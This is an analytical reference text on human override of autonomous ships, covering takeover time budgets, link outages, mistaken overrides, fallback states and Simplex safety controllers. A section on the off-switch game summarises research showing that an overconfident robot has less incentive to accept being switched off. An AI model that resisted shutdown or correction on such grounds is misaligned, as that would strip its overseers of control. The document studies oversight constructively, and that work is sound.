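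The ships are 3 nautical miles apart and close at 30 knots, so they meet in 360 seconds. The standards allow the ship 900 metres of advance in a hard turn, which it would cover in about 117 seconds at 15 knots. That leaves 243 seconds, or about four minutes, for the operator to notice the problem, regain awareness of the situation, decide and enter the command, including any delay on the link.

For any range *r*, ship length *L*, own speed *v*₁ and other ship's speed *v*₂, the time left is

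*t* = *r* / (*v*₁ + *v*₂) − 4.5*L* / *v*₁

The table gives the seconds left for two 200-metre ships at equal speeds.

| Range at the error | 10 knots each | 15 knots each | 20 knots each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 905 | 603 | 453 |
| 3 nautical miles | 365 | 243 | 183 |
| 2 nautical miles | 185 | 123 | 93 |
| 1 nautical mile | 5 | 3 | 3 |

At a range of about one nautical mile, the operator has no time left to override at any speed. Slower ships take longer to meet, but they also take longer to turn, and at that range the two effects cancel. Slowing down helps farther out. At 3 nautical miles, the operator has twice as long when both ships are traveling at 10 knots as when both are traveling at 20. A company that wants human override to work in busy waters could therefore slow its ship before it gets there, though it can't control the other ship's speed.

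Any delay in noticing reduces these times by the same amount. In the 15-knot case at 3 nautical miles, an operator who notices after one minute has 183 seconds left, after two minutes 123, and after three minutes 63. After four minutes, three seconds are left, although the ships are still about a nautical mile apart and the situation may not look urgent on screen.

The 243 seconds are only approximate, and the simplifications pull in different directions:

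- A ship doesn't need to turn a full 90 degrees to get out of the other's way, so 117 seconds may be too long. On the other hand, it loses speed in a hard turn and follows a curve, so actually completing 90 degrees would take longer than 117 seconds.
- If the range is measured between the middles of the ships, their bows meet 13 seconds early.
- If the other ship turns to starboard as it should, there is more time. If it turns to port, the operator's turn to starboard could take the ship into its path.
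- The program has held its course. If it had turned the wrong way, the ship would first have to stop swinging.

### How long people take

The best figures for people on board come from Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025). They treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from its master's point of view, since it runs without the master until the officer on watch calls for help. They asked 47 masters how long they needed after such a call to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do.

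The average response time was 2.9 minutes in emergencies and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. Masters who recalled their most stressful emergency said they took 3.1 minutes to respond and had 8.1 minutes available. For their most recent emergency, the figures were 3.2 and 10.3 minutes. They seem to respond to every call at about the same speed and find out how urgent it is when they arrive. Experience made almost no difference to the times they reported.

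In the head-on example, an average master, who takes 2.9 minutes (174 seconds) to be ready, would have 69 seconds to spare if someone called at the moment of the error. Those 69 seconds have to cover noticing, deciding and giving the order. But the timing condition uses the maximum response time, which can be much longer than the average. Nine of the 47 masters said they would need five minutes in an emergency, which is too long in this example, and the longest answer was ten minutes. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes.

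These data are weak because only 37 masters answered every question, they chose to take part, and they were estimating from memory. It is also unclear what they were timing, because the question asked for the time to reach the bridge and gain awareness, but Wróbel and colleagues later describe the answers as excluding the walk. If they do exclude it, a master in a cabin needs more than three minutes, and a remote operator already at a desk saves no time over the survey's figures.

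The masters also had an officer present who had been watching the situation and could explain it. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 of 37 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. An operator who takes over from the program on an unsupervised ship has only the information the equipment provides.

Rødseth and colleagues suggest allowing 20 minutes to wake a sleeping crew. In that time, two ships heading toward each other at 15 knots close ten nautical miles, and the turn takes about one more, so the program would have to call the crew when the other ship was still about 11 nautical miles away. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute warning may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. It seems unlikely to work near a coast, where another ship may come out from behind an island much closer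 than that.

#### Operators at a desk ashore

Remote operators need no time to reach the controls. Rødseth and Wennersberg consider it very likely that an operator who gets an alert can safely take over in less than a minute. They base this partly on car-driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough, though they acknowledge that a ship or a control centre is different. The car figure is a poor guide because a driver can look up and see the road, while an operator ashore has to work out the situation from several screens, possibly for a ship they have not looked at for ten minutes.

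Simulator studies are more relevant. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 navigators and gamers. They passively monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, with or without a decision support system, and then had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Each participant faced two such events. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the other, the participant had to detect the problem and take over.

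According to the summary of the results in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), people did worse with three vessels than with one. Having 20 seconds instead of 60 materially affected how the takeovers went, and the lack of decision support made them worse. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, which suggested that a takeover can be expected to take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

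The study by Veitch and colleagues varied five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and had only about one participant for each. A study that small can reveal a large effect of a single factor, but it's weak evidence about how the factors combine. Every participant also faced the handover before the takeover, so practice may have helped them in the takeover. Still, both experiments suggest that 20 seconds is too little to rely on, and neither shows that a minute is always enough.

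If a remote operator needs one minute to understand an error and act, the operator in the head-on example has about three minutes to notice it. Whether three minutes is enough depends heavily on how many ships the operator is monitoring. Suppose the operator looks at each ship in turn for two minutes and always spots an error when looking. With six ships, a full round takes twelve minutes, and if the error comes at a random moment, the operator will act in time in about 42 per cent of cases. With three ships the figure is 84 per cent, and with two the operator is always in time.

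Real operators would probably do worse, because they overlook things and get held up by other ships. Man and Persson describe another risk, in which an operator attributes information about one ship to another and has to discover the mistake before starting on the real problem.

Companies are cautiously increasing the number of vessels each operator supervises. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, a project at the Norwegian company Massterly received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025, moved to two vessels per operator in October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. The useful measurement is how long the operator takes to respond when something goes wrong on a ship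 they are not watching, though months of smooth operation would also be encouraging. A company could measure this response time by introducing simulated errors without warning the operator.

### The link to shore

A remote operator sees the ship after a short delay, and the operator's command takes a moment to reach it. Over a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, the signal takes roughly half a second to go both ways, and processing and video compression add to that. Two ships closing at 30 knots come 15 metres nearer each second, so even a two-second delay brings them only about 30 metres closer, which hardly matters in a six-minute encounter between large ships.

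Losing the link matters much more. A one-minute outage during the 243 seconds uses up a quarter of them, and a four-minute outage uses up nearly all of them. A poor connection can also cause delays without failing. If the camera picture is blurred or freezes, the operator may need a minute to establish what a glance out of a window would have shown.

Chapter 17 of IMO's MASS Code covers connectivity but sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum delay or a longest acceptable outage. The connection should be good enough for safe operation, taking into account factors such as bandwidth, reliability and delay. It should also allow for weather and sea conditions and keep its full capacity after a single failure. The company should set requirements for each phase of the voyage, monitor whether the link meets them, and have measures ready if it does not, including a fallback state.

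That is defensible, because a survey vessel in a harbour and an ore carrier in mid-ocean need very different links. The flag state still has to accept a specific level of link performance, which goes into the record attached to the remote centre's certificate. It would make sense to derive that figure from the time budget. If the tightest encounter in which a ship depends on its operator leaves 60 seconds to spare, a 90-second outage is unacceptable, however rare. Protection against a single failure is also limited, since a storm or a jammer can disable two separate links at once.

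When link capacity falls, IMO wants the ship to send the most important data first, in an order the company has set in advance. Override commands belong near the top. Video uses the most capacity, but an operator who loses it may lose the only evidence that a command is needed. In the crossing with the tug, the link could have carried an override but dropped the video of the three lights that would have prompted it. Sending a still picture every few seconds would be a sensible compromise.

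An override takes longer if control must first pass to another person. To prevent contradictory orders, the Code does not allow two places to control a ship at the same time, and it calls for a clear indication of which one is in control. A colleague at another control station or an officer on board who spots the danger may therefore need control transferred to them before they can act, and the company should include the transfer in the time it allows for an override.

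### When there are only seconds

Small, fast boats can leave almost no time to override them. In August 2025, Reuters reported on two accidents during US Navy tests of drone boats. Off California, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software problem, another drone boat ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the water and rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that each accident involved both software failures and human error.

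These boats turn and stop in far less space than a 200-metre ship, so *s* is small, but *h* can be smaller than the time a person needs just to understand what is happening. A boat travelling at 30 knots towards a stationary one 300 metres ahead reaches it in 19 seconds. That is less than the shorter time Veitch and colleagues gave their participants, who were already watching. In the California test, people were paying close attention, but they were watching the boat that had stalled.

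The towing accident probably left even less time, because a towline can pull a small boat over within seconds. A remote stop command might help if someone had a finger on the button and pressed it as soon as the engine's sound changed. For anyone further from the controls, the useful decisions come before the engine starts, such as physically disconnecting the drone boat's propulsion before towing it, or keeping other boats well outside the distance it can cover before a person can react. At 30 knots, with a reaction time of 20 seconds, that distance is about 310 metres.

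## What a late override can and cannot undo

An operator can take control promptly and still make matters worse. The ship has moved since the program made its decision, and other vessels may have changed their plans after seeing it turn. An override adds a second decision to the first, and the operator has to base it on the current situation.

### The crossing, two minutes after the turn

Suppose that, in the crossing with the tug, the remote operator looks at the ship two minutes after the program has turned it to starboard. The table shows four things the operator could do. As before, the figures ignore the time the ship needs to turn onto each new heading.

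| Operator's choice | Result, about 14 minutes after the program's turn |
|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | The ship hits the barge |
| Steer north again at once | The ship crosses the towline about 420 metres behind the tug |
| Go back to the old track, then steer north | The ship crosses the towline about 100 metres behind the tug |
| Hold the starboard heading for seven more minutes, then steer north | The ship passes a mile behind the tug and half a mile behind the barge |

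Most people would take undoing the turn to mean steering north or going back to the old track. Both take the ship between the tug and its barge, over a towline that could foul the propeller or drag the barge into the ship's side. The safe choice is to keep the program's new heading for longer than planned. An operator who disliked the turn but had not noticed the tow would probably have picked one of the dangerous options, and an "undo" button would have made that easier.

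An operator who can't yet tell what is wrong can also slow the ship down. Rule 8 of IMO's *COLREG* requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. If the operator halved the ship's speed nine minutes after the turn, the barge would pass about half a mile ahead, or roughly half that if the ship took five minutes to slow down. The operator wouldn't need to know which way to turn. Slowing down also suits someone who has only just looked at the screen, since Rule 7 warns against making assumptions "on the basis of scanty information".

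### Turning back while others are reacting

*Rule 8* applies to the operator's manoeuvre as much as to the program's. A change of course should be easy for other crews to see, leave a safe passing distance and not create another close-quarters situation. Crews should avoid a succession of small changes. A ship that turns away, turns back and turns away again is hard for anyone else to interpret, even if each turn made sense to whoever ordered it.

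The other vessel's duties change in the meantime. If the autonomous ship turns back, the tug's crew may decide that it is no longer keeping clear and act on their own. Under Rule 17, they should not turn to port for a vessel on their port side if they can avoid it, so the operator can expect them to turn to starboard or slow down. But if the tug slows down, a ship trying to pass behind the tow loses some clearance. The later the override, the more the operator needs to know about the tug's actions.

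Reversing a turn is most dangerous when both vessels have manoeuvred. If two ships meeting head-on have both turned to starboard, as they should, and an operator then steers one of them to port, both ships will be moving to the same side.

Something similar happened to two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, as the US Federal Aviation Administration describes in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller on the ground noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the system told them to climb and told the Boeing's crew to descend, which the Boeing's crew did. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, although the copilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the system's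 instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The system only advises pilots, and the controller had spoken first, so this was not strictly an override. But it shows what can happen when a human changes one half of a coordinated manoeuvre and the other half goes ahead. Seventeen months earlier, in Japan, a controller had mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. The system then advised the 747 to climb and a DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew followed the advice, but the 747's crew kept descending. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the 747's abrupt manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

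Aviation authorities responded by strengthening the rule against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the system's instruction and by revising the software. The 2008 version can reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps when one crew goes the wrong way.

A ban on contradicting the program would work poorly for ships. Aircraft crews have about half a minute to act, with two systems that coordinate with each other, while a ship's operator often has several minutes and may have seen a barge that the program missed. Changing the software would be more useful at sea. An autonomous navigation system could keep predicting the movements of nearby vessels after a human takes over, and warn if the new course leads to another conflict.

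### Overrides that were mistakes

In July 2006 the cruise ship Crown Princess left Port Canaveral, Florida, with 4,545 people on board. The NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) reports that the ship, under automatic steering, kept wandering around the heading the crew had set. The captain and second-in-command adjusted the settings, then left the bridge as the ship began to wander again. Two minutes later, the second officer saw the ship turning to port at nearly 20 degrees a minute and switched to manual steering.

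He meant to turn the wheel to starboard but turned it to port. Over the next minute he swung it back and forth, by as much as 45 degrees, faster than the rudders could follow. When a junior officer warned him that the rudders were at 10 degrees to port, he had already turned the wheel to starboard and said so, but he then turned it 30 degrees to port. The ship turned at up to 80 degrees a minute and leaned over by about 24 degrees. Falls and loose objects injured 298 people, 14 of them seriously.

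The NTSB blamed the wheel commands and did not list the decision to take over as a cause. An operator can therefore be right to intervene and still cause an accident by intervening badly. Professional Mariner's *Sharp heeling of cruise ship caused by steering mistake, NTSB says* reports that the officer had never made this switch to manual before and should have slowed the ship and centred the rudder. The NTSB also criticised the two senior officers for the settings they had used at high speed in shallow water.

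Switching off the automatic steering also removed a safeguard, the 10-degree limit on rudder movement that the crew had set earlier that afternoon. A designer could keep such a limit in manual control, but it might prevent an operator from turning hard enough in an emergency. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the limit until the operator deliberately releases it.

We can't learn from accident reports how often people override sound decisions, because a needless override that does no harm rarely leads to a report. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured something similar with AI models as both operator and supervisor. One model handled refunds, cancellations and stock corrections in a simulated online shop. Another saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. They tested five supervising models on 25 runs that were heading for success,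 and each model intervened needlessly in 1 to 8 of them.

These interventions did almost no harm, because the first model usually finished its task anyway. Mistakes can do much more harm on a ship at 20 knots than in a simulated shop. Still, the results suggest that even a capable supervisor will sometimes interrupt good work.

One supervising model was among the best at correcting failures afterwards, when Canale and Soulis told it that the run had failed, but the weakest at preventing them live. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45 percentage points in the first task and by 31 in the second, on the same runs. Working live, it often stepped in early to ask for more information, and the first model could still make its mistake later. If people are similar, a company can't judge its remote operators by how well they analyse old accidents.

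People may also override a sound decision because the machine has information they lack. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has physically inspected its workspace and found hazards its supervisor cannot see. An autonomous ship might turn to avoid a small boat that shows up on its infrared camera but not on the operator's screen. The turn would look pointless to the operator, who might cancel it. An operator who can see what the program is avoiding is less likely to make this mistake.

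### The harm that remains

By the time an override takes effect, some of the harm may already have happened or be too late to prevent. That harm is irrecoverable, even if someone can repair it afterwards. For example, once a ship is too close to a barge to turn away, the collision is irrecoverable, although a shipyard may be able to mend the barge.

Harms also differ in what people can do about them later. A ship that has left its route can return to it, losing only some time and fuel. Money can compensate for a damaged hull or a cancelled voyage, as with most of the Royal Majesty's losses. A death is permanent, and cleaning may remove only some of the oil from a shore. One bad turn can cause all of these harms, often starting with the reversible ones, so an override that comes too late to save the hull may still save the crew.

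The Marco Polo's grounding shows that harm can occur in stages. The ferry first touched the bottom eleven minutes before its final grounding. An override in that interval could not have undone the first impact but might have prevented the second. In the crossing with the tug, by contrast, an override can prevent the collision and all its harm, but only until the response deadline.

Sometimes the harm can't be undone by the time anyone can see a problem. In 2019 the vehicle carrier Golden Ray leaned 60 degrees in under a minute while turning out of a port in Georgia, even though the pilot and crew tried to counter it. The NTSB traced the capsizing to the chief officer, who had entered the wrong ballast quantities into the program that calculates stability. The ship was not stable enough for the turn, and steering could not correct that.

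Software engineers often deal with errors by rolling a system back to an earlier state. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this requires a clearly defined safe state, and that returning to it may be impossible after an irreversible action. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop to its exact state before any mistake. At sea, the earlier state may be unsafe even when nothing irreversible has happened. Two minutes after the program turned the ship, nobody had been harmed, but the old track now led across the towline. This is one reason the MASS Code relies on fallback states, which a ship enters from wherever it is.

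### The off-switch game

If acting first can cause harm that nobody can undo, it might seem that a machine should always ask. A simple model from AI research supports this under certain conditions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* is negative if the action is harmful. The robot has three options:

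- act at once, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell the human what it wants to do and wait, so that the human can either allow the action (worth *U*) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Writing E for the average over the robot's uncertainty, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

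Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot's average gain from waiting for the human can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose a turn has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 8 on average, because the human stops the bad turns. The robot therefore gains 6 by waiting, so it has a good reason to leave its off switch working.

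The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the turn example, suppose the human judges good and bad turns correctly with the same probability, *r*. Waiting is then worth 8*r* − 6(1 − *r*), which exceeds 2 only if *r* is above about 57 per cent.

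According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let that human switch it off, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is not much use.

All of this assumes that the robot waits for the human, that waiting has no drawbacks, and that switching the robot off leaves things no worse than before. None of these assumptions holds for an autonomous ship that acts first. It has already turned when the operator responds, waiting would have had drawbacks, and stopping it may leave it in another vessel's path.

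Some later models relax parts of the original model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has the machine choose repeatedly between acting and asking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse, and describes a way to make a late shutdown worth less than an early one. These models mainly address whether a machine would accept human control. A ship's navigation program is unlikely to resist an override, so the more useful question for a shipping company is whether to involve a human before or after the program acts.

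### When the ship does not wait

The following extension of the game is this reference's own. It compares the average cost per decision of prior approval and post-decision override, using six quantities:

- *q* is the share of the program's decisions that are wrong.
- *H* is the harm from a wrong decision that nobody corrects.
- *c* is the irrecoverable harm from a wrong decision that someone overrides.
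- *d* is the cost of waiting for approval, which the ship pays on every decision.
- *p*ₐ is the chance that a human catches a wrong decision before the act.
- *p*ₒ is the chance that a human catches it after the act, in time for an override to help.

If the ship asks first, it always pays *d*, and it suffers the full harm when the human approves a wrong decision:

cost of asking first = *d* + *q*(1 − *p*ₐ)*H*

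If it acts first, it pays nothing for waiting. A wrong decision costs *c* if someone overrides it and *H* if nobody does:

cost of acting first = *q*[*p*ₒ*c* + (1 − *p*ₒ)*H*]

Ignoring cases where a human wrongly stops a good decision, asking first is better when

*d* < *q*[(*p*ₐ − *p*ₒ)*H* + *p*ₒ*c*]

The term with *H* is the benefit of catching more errors before the act than after it. The term with *c* is the benefit of catching an error before it does any damage. The table uses *q* = 0.02, *H* = 100 and *d* = 1, so two decisions in a hundred are wrong and an uncorrected error is a hundred times as bad as waiting.

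| Situation | *p*ₐ | *p*ₒ | *c* | Asking first | Acting first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect humans, low irrecoverable harm | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Acting first |
| Perfect humans, high irrecoverable harm | 1 | 1 | 80 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Asking first |
| Humans catch more errors beforehand | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Asking first, narrowly |
| Humans are equally poor at both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Acting first |
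| Nobody notices errors after the act | 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Asking first |

If people caught every error, only the irrecoverable harm would matter, and the better choice would change at *c* = 50. When they miss some, the difference between *p*ₐ and *p*ₒ can matter more. For example, if people catch 90 per cent of errors beforehand and half of them afterwards, asking first is better even though *c* is only 30. The margin is small, though, and acting first would be better if improved displays or fewer ships per operator raised *p*ₒ from 0.5 to 0.6.

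When people are no better at checking before the program acts than after, asking them first only adds delay unless *c* is high. When nobody notices errors after the act, *c* drops out of the formula. A company's argument that an early override would leave little damage is therefore weak if nobody is likely to make one.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the errors that humans fail to stop and leaves out the sound decisions they wrongly stop. In the example, 98 per cent of decisions are sound, so even rare mistakes about them can change the result. In the narrow case in the table, asking first is better by 0.1. If the operator wrongly refused one sound decision in a hundred, at a cost of 11 each time, asking first would cost slightly more than 0.1 extra, and acting first would become better. Mistaken overrides also add to the cost of acting first. If operators wrongly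 overrode one sound decision in a thousand, at a cost of 200 each time, they would add about 0.2.

A mistaken override will often be worse than a mistaken refusal, because by then the ship is already turning and other vessels are reacting. But refusing a necessary turn can be at least as bad, because the ship holds its course towards the danger.

The value of *d* varies widely between decisions. In open water a ship can often wait a minute with almost no harm, while in a close encounter the same delay could cause a collision. The formula therefore works better for one type of decision at a time than for a whole ship. The irrecoverable harm *c* also depends on when the operator acts, so a company should average *c* over the times at which its operators actually notice errors.

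Errors are probably also much rarer than two in a hundred. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong and the other values in the narrow case are unchanged, asking first is better only if an uncorrected error does about 18,000 times as much harm as the wait. A fatal collision could easily do that much harm, but most decisions can't lead to one. This is a good argument for requiring approval only for decisions that are unusually risky or error-prone.

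If the program asked for approval of every decision, the checks would also get worse. An operator with six ships that each make 50 decisions a day would have 300 to approve. At a minute each, this would take five hours, and *p*ₐ would probably fall long before the end of the shift. The formula treats *p*ₐ as fixed, although it depends on how often the program asks.

Adding up average losses also assumes that deaths and delays can be measured on one scale, and that it doesn't matter who bears them. The shipping company pays for delays, but the tug's crew may be hurt in a collision. A company that counts only its own losses in *H* will conclude too readily that its ships should act first.

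### One faulty program on many ships

The formula applies to one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for whether a hundred ships make separate errors or share the same one. Suppose each ship in a fleet of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, one ship is flawed on average, and the chance that more than five are is less than one in a thousand. If all the ships run the same program, which has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the average is still one ship, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole fleet is flawed.

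Shared software can also weaken a protection in COLREG. Rule 17 lets the stand-on vessel act when the give-way vessel doesn't. This works because a second crew may notice what the first has missed. If both ships run the same program, it may make the same error on each, and neither will act.

An override corrects only the ship that receives it. If an operator recognised the tow and steered the cargo ship clear of the barge, every other ship with that program would still be unable to recognise tows. The override might hide the flaw, because nobody has to investigate if there is no accident. A company should therefore treat any override of a silent error as a sign of a possible fault in its whole fleet until an engineer has found the cause.

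The MASS Code partly addresses faults that affect a whole fleet. Under the Code, a ship's risk assessment should cover failures caused by flawed work processes or the structure of a system, as well as random ones. The measures against these failures should account for events that affect several systems at once. But the assessment is for one ship and its remote centre, and it does not clearly require anyone to consider a fault across a fleet. Under the Code, dedicated people, including the master, should also be able to take control of a ship when an emergency alarm sounds. A centre with one operator for six ships could not provide dedicated people for each ship if all six had the same emergency at once.

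Sharing software also has an advantage, because a correction made after one accident can make many other ships safer if their owners install it. Most large passenger ships had the same make of navigation system as the Crown Princess, and the Royal Majesty had carried an earlier version. After the Crown Princess accident, according to the NTSB, the manufacturer changed the software to warn crews when they were going too fast for the depth of water.

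Until a correction is ready, the company has to decide what its other ships should do. Finding one error makes similar ones more likely elsewhere, which raises *q* for that type of decision. With the values from the narrow case, asking first is better if *d* is less than 55*q*. If the company now thinks that one in five decisions about tugs may be wrong, this limit rises from 1.1 to 11. The ships should then ask before manoeuvring around a tug whenever there is time to wait, even if they still act first around other vessels. The operators now know what to look for, so their checks should also improve.

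Ordering every ship to pass at least a mile behind any tug, where there is room, would protect the barges with less risk than stopping the whole fleet at once, which would leave some ships stopped in narrow channels or busy traffic lanes. If the program turned out to be sound, the order would have caused only a few detours, while stopping the fleet would have repeated the same mistaken override on every ship.

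## What the ship does until a human takes over

When a ship's program reaches its limits, the ship still has to do something in the minutes before a human takes control. Stopping suddenly can endanger a single ship as well as a fleet, and a bad choice can leave the human too late to correct it.

### From operational envelope to contingency plan

The MASS Code that IMO adopted sets out what should happen as a ship's condition gets worse. It starts from the operational envelope, which describes the whole ship's capabilities and limits, such as where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and which tasks people do. Each automated system has its own operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it works as intended.

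Suppose a cargo ship with nobody on board has two cameras, and its envelope requires at least one that can see.

1. One camera fails. The camera system has left its design domain, but the ship is still within its envelope. The Code calls this a degraded state, and the ship can sail on.
2. Fog blinds the other camera. The ship has now left its envelope, so it notifies the remote operator and enters a fallback state that the company defined in advance, such as slowing down and staying in open water.
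3. The engine stops, and the ship can no longer maintain the fallback state. The company activates a contingency plan, such as calling a tug.

The company must define in advance how the ship enters each fallback state, what it does while in it and how it recovers, and all of this must be testable. A fallback state should keep the situation from getting worse and should not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. A flag state cannot waive these provisions.

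Some fallbacks deliberately block an override. If intruders have compromised the remote operations centre, the ship should be able to cut its connection to the centre, which also stops genuine operators there from correcting the ship. It then stays in a fallback state until it can connect to a secure centre or someone takes control from another place, possibly on board. This is sensible, but the fallback state may have to last for hours.

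The Code doesn't specify a manoeuvre for a fallback state. It only requires supporting equipment, such as an anchor that works remotely or automatically and machinery that tolerates a lost link. It also uses "fallback state" inconsistently. By its definition, a ship enters a fallback state when it can't stay within its envelope, but the chapter on system design uses the term for continuing to operate at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. Two companies could therefore classify the same fault differently, and only one of their operators would get a fallback alert.

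Under the Code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" if, for example, it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident. In the crossing with the tug, the ship was arguably in an unsafe state from the moment it turned, because the program could not recognise tows. But a ship enters a fallback state only after something detects a problem, and nothing had detected this one.

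### Stopping, drifting, holding position or carrying on

In the 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's collection, Rødseth points out that no state makes a ship completely safe from every outside force. Engineers therefore speak of a minimum risk condition. The paper describes two levels, taken from DNV. In the milder one, some systems still work and the ship may recover, though it may not be able to stay in that condition for long. In the last resort, such as dropping anchor or shutting down the engine, the ship must be able to stay as it is until help arrives.

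The risk that remains in a minimum risk condition can exceed the accepted level. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which concerns remotely operated vehicles, cites work that distinguishes this condition from a safe state for that reason. IMO sets a stricter standard, which rules out fallback states with intolerable risk. A ship with a failing engine in a storm may have no option that meets this standard.

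The best choice depends on where the ship is and what has failed.

| Action | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Open water, when the fault does not affect navigation | Relies on a picture of the surroundings that may be wrong |
| Slow down | Most places, if the ship can still steer | The rudder works poorly at very low speed |
| Stop and drift | Open sea with plenty of room downwind | The ship can't quickly get out of another vessel's way |
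| Hold position | Sheltered water, for vessels with suitable thrusters | Most cargo ships have one propeller and one rudder, and can't do it |
| Anchor | Fairly shallow water away from traffic, cables and pipelines | Impossible in deep water, and the anchor may drag |

If the ship drifts, its distance from the nearest hazard limits how long the operator has to take over. A ship drifting towards a coast at 2 knots will reach it in two and a half hours from 5 nautical miles away, but in half an hour from 1 nautical mile away.

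Stopping in a traffic lane is risky because other ships are following. A ship 1.5 nautical miles behind at 12 knots reaches a stopped ship in seven and a half minutes, and its crew may not expect an obstacle there. Under COLREG, vessels must avoid anchoring in traffic lanes as far as practicable. A ship that stops without anchoring still counts as under way, so it has to give way to a vessel crossing from starboard. Other vessels must keep clear of a ship that is "not under command", meaning one that exceptional circumstances prevent from manoeuvring as the rules require. A ship with a working engine that is waiting for its operator does not clearly qualify.

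In a lane, a ship that can still navigate would usually do better to slow to a steady speed and leave the lane where there is room. Christensen and colleagues note that stopping to wait for a human is not always possible and can increase the risk. A company should therefore choose a fallback for each stretch of the route. The record attached to the ship's certificate allows for this, because it should state any differences between voyage phases.

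In the crossing with the tug, stopping would have worked well, but nothing triggered it. If the ship had begun to stop two minutes after the program's turn and kept its heading, it would have come to rest about 0.9 nautical miles short of the tow's path, and the tug and barge would have passed ahead. This assumes that the ship needed the full 3,000 metres that the manoeuvring standards allow a 200-metre ship.

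### A simpler controller in reserve

Engineers can also pair a complex program with a simpler one that they trust more. This arrangement is called the Simplex design, and the general approach is called runtime assurance. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the design and gives the Boeing 777 as one example. The 777 had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747.

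On a ship, the complex program would normally steer. The simple controller would know only a few manoeuvres, such as a hard turn or a stop, and engineers would have verified that it performs them correctly. A separate monitor decides which of the two is in control. Let *R* be the set of situations from which the simple controller can still keep the ship safe, and Δ the time between checks. The complex program may keep control only while

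every situation the ship could reach within Δ is in *R*

Suppose a 200-metre ship is heading towards a fixed platform at 12 knots. The simple controller's hard turn may need 900 metres, and the ship covers about 62 metres between checks ten seconds apart. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the ship is still at least 962 metres away, plus whatever clearance the company wants. Nobody has to understand how the complex program chooses its course, which is a great advantage if that program is a neural network.

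*ACCESS* (2024) describes a similar safety layer for an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond. The layer has four modes: operator control, normal operation, high caution and collision avoidance. When the vehicle runs autonomously, the layer is responsible for meeting the safety requirements and can take evasive action. The vehicle may not run autonomously close to the pond's wall or just below the surface, where it could cause a dangerous splash. Under operator control, the layer passes the operator's commands to the autopilot, so the design protects much less against a mistaken override.

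A pond is an easy case because its walls do not move. At sea, *R* depends on what other ships do, so engineers can verify the simple controller only under assumptions about how those ships behave. In a crowded strait, the monitor may have no safe simple manoeuvre to switch to. Switching can also confuse other crews if the simple controller reverses a turn they have already seen.

Like any other check, the monitor would have missed the barge if it had relied on the navigation program's list of vessels. If it had instead treated every echo in the unfiltered radar picture as a possible obstacle, it might have saved the barge, but waves would also have triggered evasive turns. A reasonable compromise would be for the ship to slow down and alert the operator when an unexplained echo appears near its planned track, and to turn hard only for confirmed obstacles.

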